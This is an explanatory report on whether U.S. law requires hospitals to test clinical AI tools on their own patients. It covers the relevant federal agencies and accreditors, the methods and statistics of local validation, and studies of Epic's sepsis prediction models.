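# Do U.S. rules require hospitals to test clinical AI on their own patients before using it?

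## What local testing of clinical AI is, and who could require it

Clinical AI is software that uses patient data to give doctors and nurses something to act on, such as a risk estimate or a draft note. U.S. hospitals build some of these tools themselves, buy others, and get others with their electronic health record, the system in which staff write notes, order tests and look up results. A tool that is accurate in the hospital where it was built can be inaccurate in another. A hospital can check for this through local testing, which means measuring the tool's accuracy on its own patients.

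No general federal rule requires hospitals to test a clinical AI tool on their own patients before using it. Some related rules apply to software makers, not hospitals, and others cover issues related to accuracy, such as discrimination. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen found it unclear who in the United States should write the rules, who should check the tools and who should pay when they go wrong.

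### The tools

A predictive tool is software that uses patient data to estimate a diagnosis, risk or outcome and shows the result to clinicians. Many health record systems come with risk scores, which are one example. A readmission score, for instance, uses a patient's age, diagnoses, test results and earlier hospital stays to estimate the chance that the patient will be back within a month of going home. A nurse who sees a high score at discharge may arrange a follow-up call. Other scores run in the background and set off an alert when a patient's risk passes a threshold, such as the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

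Image-reading programs also fit that definition, though they work from X-rays, CT scans or tissue slides and often come from a separate company. One might check head scans for signs of bleeding and move suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide by attorneys at Jones Walker, radiology accounts for roughly three-quarters of the AI devices the federal government has authorised.

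Generative tools produce text. The most common is the AI scribe, which records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note. According to Chambers, large health systems went from small pilots to mass use of scribes in barely two years. Other generative tools answer clinicians' questions or suggest treatments. These tools are harder to test than risk scores because the tester must first decide what counts as an error. A readmission prediction can be checked against whether the patient was readmitted, but two good doctors may write different notes about the same visit, and a draft can be correct in every sentence and still leave out a drug allergy.

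Hospitals also use AI for billing and scheduling, and insurers use it to approve or deny coverage. This report does not cover those uses because they raise other questions.

### Why accuracy does not travel

Developers build a risk score from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known, by fitting a formula that links the data to the outcomes. Some patterns in those records come from biology and hold nearly everywhere. For example, a sharp fall in blood pressure is a bad sign in any hospital. Other patterns are specific to the place that supplied the records, and the fitting procedure cannot separate the two kinds.

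Patients differ from one hospital to another. Records from a city teaching hospital may include few people like a rural hospital's very old patients with several chronic illnesses. A resting heart rate that is a warning sign in one group may be normal in the other.

Differences in care are easier to miss. A formula can end up relying on doctors' decisions that appear in the medical record. If doctors at one hospital order a blood test only for patients they already worry about, the order alone predicts that a patient will get worse, even before the result comes back. If another hospital runs the same test on everyone who comes through the emergency department, the order doesn't help predict who will get worse, and a formula that gives it weight will raise the estimated risk of people who are fine. Differences in treatment matter too. When nurses call every frail patient the day after discharge,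 fewer of those patients are readmitted, so a readmission score developed at a hospital without such calls will overestimate their risk.

Hospitals and wards also record data differently. One ward may enter vital signs every hour and another every eight hours, and two laboratories may report the same substance in different units. Someone connecting the tool to the record system may link it to the wrong field, so that it computes every score with a value missing, possibly without showing an error message. The make and settings of the scanner can similarly affect image programs, and accents, background noise or the layout of the note may affect AI scribes.

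Even if two hospitals were otherwise alike, a difference in how common a disease is would change how often any tool's alerts are correct. Suppose a hypothetical tool flags 80% of patients who have a condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. At a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the condition, the tool flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 others, so 47% of its alerts are correct. At a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 have it, the tool flags 16 of them and 98 of the 980 others, so 14% of its alerts are correct. The tool catches the same share of sick patients at both hospitals, but staff at the second get about six false alarms for each true one, compared with about one at the first. A vendor could therefore mislead the second hospital by accurately reporting the 47% figure from the first.

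Some tools may lose very little performance when used at a new hospital. But a hospital can't work out the loss from the vendor's figures alone, because the loss depends on facts about the hospital that those figures don't include.

### What counts as local validation

Local validation means measuring how well a tool performs on a hospital's own patients and data, before or after it goes into use. In the simplest version, the hospital picks past patients whose outcomes it knows, runs the tool on the data available at the time, and compares the tool's output with what happened. Either hospital staff or the vendor can run the test, as long as it uses the hospital's patients.

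External validation is a broader term that means measuring a tool's performance on data from anywhere other than where it was developed. Suppose a company fits a score to the records of one Boston hospital and then tests it at hospitals in Ohio and Texas. This external validation is much better evidence than the Boston figures alone, but for a hospital in Montana it is still evidence about other hospitals' patients. An average over many sites can also hide a site where the tool did badly, and the Montana hospital has no way of knowing whether it resembles that site. If the Montana hospital tests the tool on its own records, the test is a local validation for the hospital and another external validation for the company. When a hospital has built a tool in-house, a test on its own patients is local but not external.

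A validation also measures a tool's performance only at the time of testing. Patients, treatments, laboratory equipment and the software itself change, and the resulting change in the tool's performance over time is called drift. Monitoring means repeating the measurement while the tool is in use, to detect drift. The guidance that Palmieri and colleagues discuss separates validation on local patient data and workflows, done before a tool goes live, from continuous monitoring afterwards.

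A tool's accuracy is easier to measure before clinicians see its output, because once they act on it, their actions change the outcomes. If a patient with a high readmission score gets a follow-up call and therefore stays well at home, the record shows a high score and no readmission, which looks like a wrong prediction. A hospital that starts measuring only after launch has to separate these prevented readmissions from the tool's actual errors.

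Hospitals take other steps with a new tool that can be mistaken for local validation. Technical staff check that the alert appears on the right screen, a committee reads the vendor's documents, and nurses get training. These steps are useful, but a hospital could complete them all and still not know how often the tool is right about the hospital's own patients.

### Which obligations bind

Advice to hospitals often says that they "must" test clinical AI locally. The law firm Jimerson Birr's *Healthcare AI Regulation 2025* (2026), for example, says that health care organisations must validate AI tools in their own setting before clinical use, because patients, workflows and working conditions differ. This is sound as a description of good practice, but it overstates what general federal law requires. To tell whether a "must" is a legal requirement for a hospital, one has to ask who wrote it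 and whom it binds.

A statute is a law that Congress or a state legislature has passed, and it binds whomever it names. A regulation comes from an agency, which can act only within the powers that a statute gives it. Usually the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. The rule has the force of law, and the agency can repeal it by following the same steps.

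Statutes and regulations are both binding, but many of those that matter for clinical AI apply to software companies. Requiring a developer to test its tool somewhere doesn't require a hospital to test it again. Other rules apply only to those who opt in. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule on health record software, ONC, the federal health IT office, describes its certification program as voluntary, and a developer that doesn't want the certificate can ignore the requirements. In practice, developers that want to sell to hospitals have less choice, because hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare program on data exchange.

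Agency guidance ranks lower. In it, an agency explains how it reads the law and what it plans to enforce. Guidance doesn't bind companies or hospitals by itself, but a company that departs from it risks enforcement, and one that follows it can expect the agency not to take action. If an agency says in guidance that it won't enforce a requirement against some kind of software, the practical effect can be large even though the law stays the same.

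Accreditation standards are private rules. An accreditor inspects a hospital against them, and Medicare can accept the result as proof that the hospital meets the government's conditions for payment. Palmieri and colleagues call accreditation requirements a precondition for billing public and private insurers. That is slightly too strong for Medicare, since a hospital may choose inspection by a state agency instead, but a hospital that relies on accreditation can hardly ignore the standards. An accreditor may also publish advice that is not part of its standards, and a hospital can ignore that advice without losing its accreditation.

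A contract binds only the parties who sign it. A hospital can write into a purchase agreement that the vendor must hand over its test results, help with a local test, or take the tool back if accuracy falls below an agreed level. Whether the hospital gets these terms depends largely on its bargaining power and on whether anyone there thinks to ask. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay addressed to health systems, predicts that hospitals will rely more on contracts because the federal government is withdrawing a rule that made developers disclose such information.

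Unlike all of these, courts get involved after a patient has been harmed. Palmieri and colleagues point out that a judge or jury may consider guidance from respected bodies when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. A hospital can therefore lose money for not following guidance, even if no inspector enforces it.

### The bodies

Four of the relevant bodies are part of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that meets the legal definition of a device, and deals mainly with manufacturers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification program for health record software. Certification indicates that a product is secure and functional (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Documents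 from the past few years may call the office ASTP/ONC, a name it dropped in October 2026.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, and oversees Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people on low incomes. CMS also writes the Conditions of Participation, the health and safety rules a hospital must meet to receive payment from those programs. This gives it more direct power over hospitals than the FDA or ONC has. The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the ban on discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and a regulation under that ban covers tools that support decisions about patient care.

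The Joint Commission, a nongovernmental body, is the main accreditor of American hospitals. It has worked on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies. Chambers reports that the Joint Commission plans a voluntary certification for health care organisations that use AI.

The states license hospitals and health professionals, and their courts hear most malpractice cases. They also pass their own AI laws, and with Congress doing little, Chambers considers them the primary source of new law on AI in health care. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws. The order doesn't cancel any of them, and they stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

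### Where matters stand in December 2026

None of these bodies has created a general federal requirement for local testing in the past year. Congress had passed no significant law aimed at AI in health care by the spring, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Regulation* (2026). Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* also reports no comprehensive federal AI statute, but it lists many older kinds of law that apply to hospitals when they use AI, including laws on privacy, discrimination and medical devices.

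The agencies have mostly moved towards fewer requirements. In August, The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) warned that the government was about to weaken its oversight, citing mainly ONC's proposal to cut back certification. ONC issued the final rule in October, and the repeal of its disclosure requirements for predictive tools takes effect on December 28. On November 5, CMS proposed trimming the Conditions of Participation. An investor newsletter, *The Emergency Training Rule Costs Hospitals $173 Million a Year* (Gayed, 2026), says the proposal would mainly repeal staff training and obstetric requirements, and would add a consent rule for collecting birth tissue. The proposal is not yet in effect and is open for public comment until January 11, 2027.

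The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*) and had received hundreds of comments from patients, providers and manufacturers by early November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The paper is not binding, and any rule that results from it is some way off. The health sector has also been asking HHS for help with evaluating AI tools, a more modest request than a rule, according to responses to a department-wide inquiry that Olsen (2026) described in June in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*.

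## How a hospital tests a prediction tool on its own patients

### Use, threshold and outcome

A local test starts with deciding what the tool is for. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, bringing a tool into care begins with defining who will receive its output, when it will run, what information it will have by then and what action will follow. A hospital might use a sepsis score to page a rapid-response team whose job is to check on patients, or to alert a doctor in the middle of other work. The team can tolerate more false alarms than the doctor, so the hospital needs to choose between them before it can say how accurate the tool needs to be.

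Next, the hospital picks the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but produces more false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be based on medical consequences, not statistics. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to operate more extensively once the estimate reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that a patient needed. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A hospital that keeps the vendor's default threshold therefore accepts a judgement about this trade-off that its own doctors may not share.

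The hospital also has to define the outcome precisely enough for a computer to find it in the records. Readmission is easy to define, but sepsis is hard because doctors diagnose it from a combination of signs and several official definitions exist. Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the northeastern United States, tested a sepsis tool from Epic Systems, the largest American maker of hospital record software. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the tool's scores with three definitions. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of hospital visits under the definition researchers mostly use, 2.0% under one for public health surveillance and 1.2% under the one behind Medicare's quality reporting. The tool's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A vendor and a hospital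 can therefore report quite different accuracy for the same tool without either making a mistake. The team also read 35 randomly chosen records to check that their searches had found the right patients.

### Past records, then a silent trial

The quickest test is to run the tool on the past records of every patient it would have scored in a chosen period. Staff have to leave out anything added to the record after the time of the prediction, such as a diagnosis code entered after discharge, because the tool won't have it in real use. For the same reason, they discard any prediction the tool makes after the outcome has begun. If the vendor or the hospital has adjusted the tool to local data, the test must use different patients from those used for the adjustment. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits from 2024.

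In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data but clinicians don't see its output. Mass General Brigham ran one for five and a half months, covering 198,494 visits. The tool scored every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes, and the record system stored the hidden scores. Since nobody acted on the scores, they couldn't affect patients' outcomes.

A silent trial can also reveal technical faults that don't appear in older data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The team had built a tool that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The tool had an AUC of 0.90 on images set aside from the original collection. In the silent trial, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney.

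The AUC fell mainly because the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them in, the AUC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached about 0.91 in a second silent trial. The researchers had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right, but giving the tool each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. If a hospital had started using the tool because of its original AUC, the tool would have predicted surgery for everyone.

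Hospitals have little guidance on how to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found researchers vary greatly in how they run these trials and what they measure. A vendor's statement that a tool "passed a silent trial" therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how long the trial ran, how the outcome was defined and what the results were.

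### What to measure

At a given threshold, each patient falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) have the condition and set off an alert, while false negatives (FN) have the condition but don't set off an alert. False positives (FP) set off an alert without having the condition, and true negatives (TN) neither have the condition nor set off an alert. The usual measures come from these counts or from the scores themselves.

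| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | False alarms: a tool that flags everyone gets 100% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Missed cases: a tool that flags no one gets 100% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | Missed cases; it also shifts with how common the condition is |
| AUC | Probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it (a tie counts as half) | Whether the predicted risks are right, and how many false alarms staff will face |
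| Calibration intercept | *a* in: log-odds of outcome = *a* + log-odds of predicted risk (ideal: 0) | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Calibration slope | *b* in: log-odds of outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of predicted risk (ideal: 1) | Predictions that are all too high or all too low |

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk estimate from the ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then get an estimate under 1%. They also reject the idea that an AUC above some level makes a tool useful. Overall accuracy, the share of patients a tool classifies correctly, is even less informative for rare conditions, because a tool that never sounds an alert is right 98% of the time if 2% of patients have the condition.

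Calibration concerns whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. The table's formulas use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The analyst estimates the intercept with the slope fixed at 1. An intercept above 0 means that the predicted risks are too low overall, and one below 0 means that they are too high. The analyst estimates the slope by letting both the intercept and the slope vary. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

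When researchers tested the ovarian tumour model on 894 new patients, it ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.91, and its slope was close to ideal at 0.93. But its intercept was 0.81, and 23% more of the women had cancer than the model had predicted. At that intercept, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a real risk of about 20%, so a surgeon using the 10% threshold would undertreat some women. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend plotting predicted against observed risk, because a tool can overestimate risk in one range and underestimate it in another even when its slope and intercept are close to ideal.

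Some tools produce a score rather than a probability. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but at Mass General Brigham a score of 60 did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. A hospital has to convert such scores into risks before it can judge their calibration, and it should warn clinicians not to read the scores as percentages.

### How prevalence changes the workload

The positive predictive value (PPV) follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

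PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a hospital where 7% of patients have the condition, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.186), or about 23%. At a hospital where 2% have it, the same tool's PPV is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.196), or about 8%. Staff handle about 4 alerts for each true case found at the first hospital and about 13 at the second. Per 1,000 patients, the tool produces 242 alerts at the first hospital and 212 at the second. These totals are similar because most alerts concern patients without the condition, but the number of true cases among them falls from 56 to 16.

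Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does relative to the benefit of finding a case. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which weights each false alarm by that ratio and subtracts the total from the number of true cases found. If staff would accept nine fruitless checks to find one patient, each false alarm counts as a ninth of a true case. Per 1,000 patients, the net benefit at the first hospital is then 56 − 186/9, or about 35. At the second it is 16 − 196/9, or about −6, so that hospital would do better with no alerts than with alerts at that threshold.

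These numbers are realistic. At a score of 9, the tool at Mass General Brigham flagged 82% of visits with sepsis and 19% of visits without it. Because 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, the PPV was 11%, or about nine flagged visits per true case. Dutta and colleagues chose that score because it best balanced sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object to this method because it treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. A score of 9 is a reasonable starting point for a hospital's discussion, but staff still have to say whether they can respond to alerts on a fifth of all visits.

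### Patient groups, the decision and the record

A tool can perform well overall but poorly for some patients. Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston, ran Epic's sepsis tool silently at a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall AUC of 0.86, but only 0.75 for patients over 69. With the same threshold for all ages, the tool flagged about 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, compared with less than 1% of those under 34. It missed 65% of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 33% in the older group.

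Results can differ by ward too. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly all patients are very ill and so harder for the tool to tell apart. The health system's two smallest hospitals had only 102 sepsis cases between them during the trial, so a small hospital testing alone may need a long time to collect enough cases to judge the tool.

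The hospital then decides whether to adopt, adjust or reject the tool. If the tool ranks patients poorly, changing the threshold won't help much. If it ranks them well but the risks it predicts are too high or too low, a simple statistical correction can fix the calibration, though as Van Calster and colleagues note, it can't improve the ranking. If the main problem is false alarms, the hospital can raise the threshold, limit the tool to certain wards or send the alerts to someone with time to check them. Rejecting the tool is easier if the committee wrote down the minimum acceptable performance before seeing the results.

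A useful record of the decision includes the tool's version, the test dates, the outcome definition, the threshold, the results overall and by group, and who approved the tool and why. Without this record, staff can't tell later whether drift or a software update has changed the tool's performance.

### Epic's first sepsis model

The best-known local test of a hospital AI tool was done at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and published in 2021. Researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model, then used at hundreds of hospitals, on about 38,500 past stays by more than 27,000 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that they found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. At the hospital's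 chosen threshold, the model flagged 18% of patients, of whom 12% had sepsis, and missed 67% of all patients with sepsis. If clinicians had re-examined a patient after every alert to look for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have examined 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

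Epic disputed the conclusions. Its spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before launch, and had used a low threshold that would suit a rapid-response team trying to catch as many possible cases as it can. In a statement that TechTarget published, Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had counted the same 183 patients as evidence against the model, because that was only 7% of the patients with sepsis.

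The threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and a higher threshold would have caught even fewer than the 33% of cases the model caught. Epic's point about tuning is more persuasive, but it also supports local testing, since a hospital has to measure the results to know whether tuning worked. Different definitions of sepsis may account for part of the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

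Later results make it unlikely that Michigan was an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first model and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of them, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

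A 2024 study at Michigan raised a different problem, that the model's predictions may partly have reflected what doctors already suspected. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% with only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection, so a test that counts predictions from the whole stay credits the tool with detecting what doctors had already suspected.

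### The revised model and other tools

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that addressed some of these criticisms and let hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. The table compares its results with those from Mass General Brigham, which also adjusted the model, and Tufts, which didn't.

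| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 60% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 60% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 37 | 60% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 35 | 60% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham | 2.9% | 9 | 82% | 11% | 0.89 |
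| Tufts Medicine | 3.3% | 25 | 62% | 15% | 0.86 |

The revised model clearly outperformed the original, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients at Wong and colleagues' four health systems. The revised model's AUCs also roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. But more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed one of 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. Michigan also had more than twice MetroHealth's rate of sepsis but a lower PPV, because the tool's specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in the complex patients of large referral hospitals. To calculate PPV, a hospital needs the tool's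 sensitivity and specificity on its own patients.

The four-system results may also make the tool look somewhat better than it is. Clinicians could see the alerts during the study, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advised that the scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that follows the same advice should report them separately, since the tool can't help them.

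The result also depends on how a test counts predictions. Tuttle and colleagues got their AUC of 0.86 by counting each stay once, using the highest score before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. They then checked every hour whether a patient with a high score developed sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse on shift wants to know. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Mass General Brigham found an AUC of 0.84 with a similar eight-hour window. Its model was trained locally, unlike the Tufts model, but the two teams also counted predictions differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much local training helped.

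Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours to spare their staff. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues tried one, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come just before sepsis began. A hospital that plans to mute alerts therefore needs to test the tool with muting on.

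Other tools have performed well in new hospitals. Duke University's health system developed a model called Sepsis Watch. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 past emergency visits at Summa Health, a community system, and found an AUC between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had an average AUC of 0.79 in the studies that Patel and colleagues combined. That is close to the 0.80 that Epic reported, but the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across the groups of patients tested. Epic and its critics now largely agree that hospitals should test such tools locally. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson objects that most of the combined studies cover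 first-generation models, but says that the call for local validation matches Epic's advice to customers.

### Accuracy and benefit

An accurate alert helps a patient only if it tells staff something new, they act on it, and the action does some good. A hospital can partly check the first condition by comparing the time of each alert with the first sign that doctors suspected a problem. At Emory, the revised model's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 hours before that sign, and at Michigan 7.1 hours. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC did not fall when researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before doctors first ordered lactate, a blood test often used when they are worried about sepsis. Some of the tool's accuracy may therefore have come from doctors' suspicions.

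A silent trial can't check the other two conditions, because no one sees the alerts. Once the tool is live, nurses may learn to dismiss an alert that is wrong nine times out of ten, or doctors may give antibiotics to people who don't need them. Dutta and colleagues caution that a tool that does well in a silent trial may not benefit patients, and they know of only one study that suggests Epic's model improved outcomes. That study found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. But the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking for sepsis diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alerts save no lives.

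A stronger test would show the alerts on some randomly chosen wards, hide them on others, and compare all patients' outcomes, whether or not they were diagnosed with sepsis. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 paper that argues for judging AI tools by patients' outcomes, says that randomised trials are expensive and that silent trials can help narrow down what is worth testing in one. A tool with only moderate accuracy can still be worth having if it directs a scarce follow-up test to the patients most likely to need it.

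## What the FDA reviews before sale and what it leaves out

The hospitals described so far tested their tools by choice. For some tools, the manufacturer must give the FDA evidence of accuracy before selling them. But this review covers only software that legally counts as a medical device, and the FDA checks whether a tool works for the kind of patient it is meant for, not whether it works at a particular hospital.

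### Which software is a device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device by its purpose, regardless of the technique it uses. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the definition, which covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" and products intended to cure, treat or prevent disease. A formula with six inputs and a neural network with a billion parameters are therefore both devices if a company sells them to diagnose pneumonia.

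In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software for running a health care facility, keeping patient records, storing or displaying data, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It also lists decision support software that meets certain conditions, which is the most important exclusion for predictive tools. AI scribes are probably excluded too, at least if they only draft notes. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that the FDA has said documentation tools may not be devices.

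### The routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Makers of devices in every class must register with the agency, list their products, report adverse events and follow quality rules. The evidence they submit before sale depends on the device's class and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

Most AI devices are in Class II and go through 510(k) review, named after a section of the Act. The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale by comparing their intended use, technology and performance test results. A company with a new program for finding bleeding on head scans would typically run it on past scans that radiologists have labelled, and report a sensitivity and specificity close to those of the earlier product. The company doesn't normally have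 to show that patients fare better with the program. The earlier product may have reached the market by comparison with a still older one.

If a low- or moderate-risk device has no earlier product to compare with, its maker can use the De Novo route. The FDA then creates a new category and sets "special controls", requirements that address the risks of that kind of device. Later makers of similar products must meet the same controls, but they can use the 510(k) route with the first product as their comparison. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two recent additions to the device regulations. One covers software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a treatment that destroys diseased tissue, and the other software that analyses pictures from a swallowed capsule camera. The controls for the capsule software address risks such as algorithm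 failure and false positives. Both classifications first applied in December 2023, almost three years before the regulations were published.

Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Their makers must produce clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, and a comparison with an older product is not enough. Few AI tools have taken this route. The Congressional Research Service put the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450 in June 2026. Most were in radiology, cardiology and neurology, and most were cleared through 510(k).

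### What the evidence can tell a hospital

Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device center, said in April that makers must train AI on data that reflect the intended use population and should validate it in that population, MedTech Dive reported. The intended use population is everyone the tool is for, such as adults who have a head scan after an injury. A maker can satisfy the FDA with a representative sample of these people even if the tool performs poorly at some hospitals.

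Testing at several sites reduces that risk. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises on device regulation, has said the FDA has long urged makers to validate at more than one site, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in “FDA Regulation of AI Complicated by Hospital's Use of In-House Algorithms”*. For most buyers, though, this is still external validation, not a test on their own patients.

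Hospitals often can't find out whether the maker's test patients resembled their own. Chambers cites a review of 692 authorised AI devices. The race or ethnicity of the people tested was reported for only 3.6% of the devices (about 25), and any socioeconomic data for only about six. Age was not reported for 81.6% (about 565). Tufts found that age alone can matter a great deal when it tested Epic's sepsis tool. The review doesn't show that makers skipped these analyses, since a company may give the FDA details that it doesn't publish. But a hospital has only the published record and whatever it can get from the vendor.

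The FDA may ask for more in future. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a product over its life, including dealing with bias and monitoring the product after sale. In August 2026, Chambers described this draft as low on the agency's list, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. The final version would still be advice to manufacturers.

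### The four conditions for decision support

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act sets out when decision support software is not a device. The software must meet all four conditions, and each depends on what the software is intended to do:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
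2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

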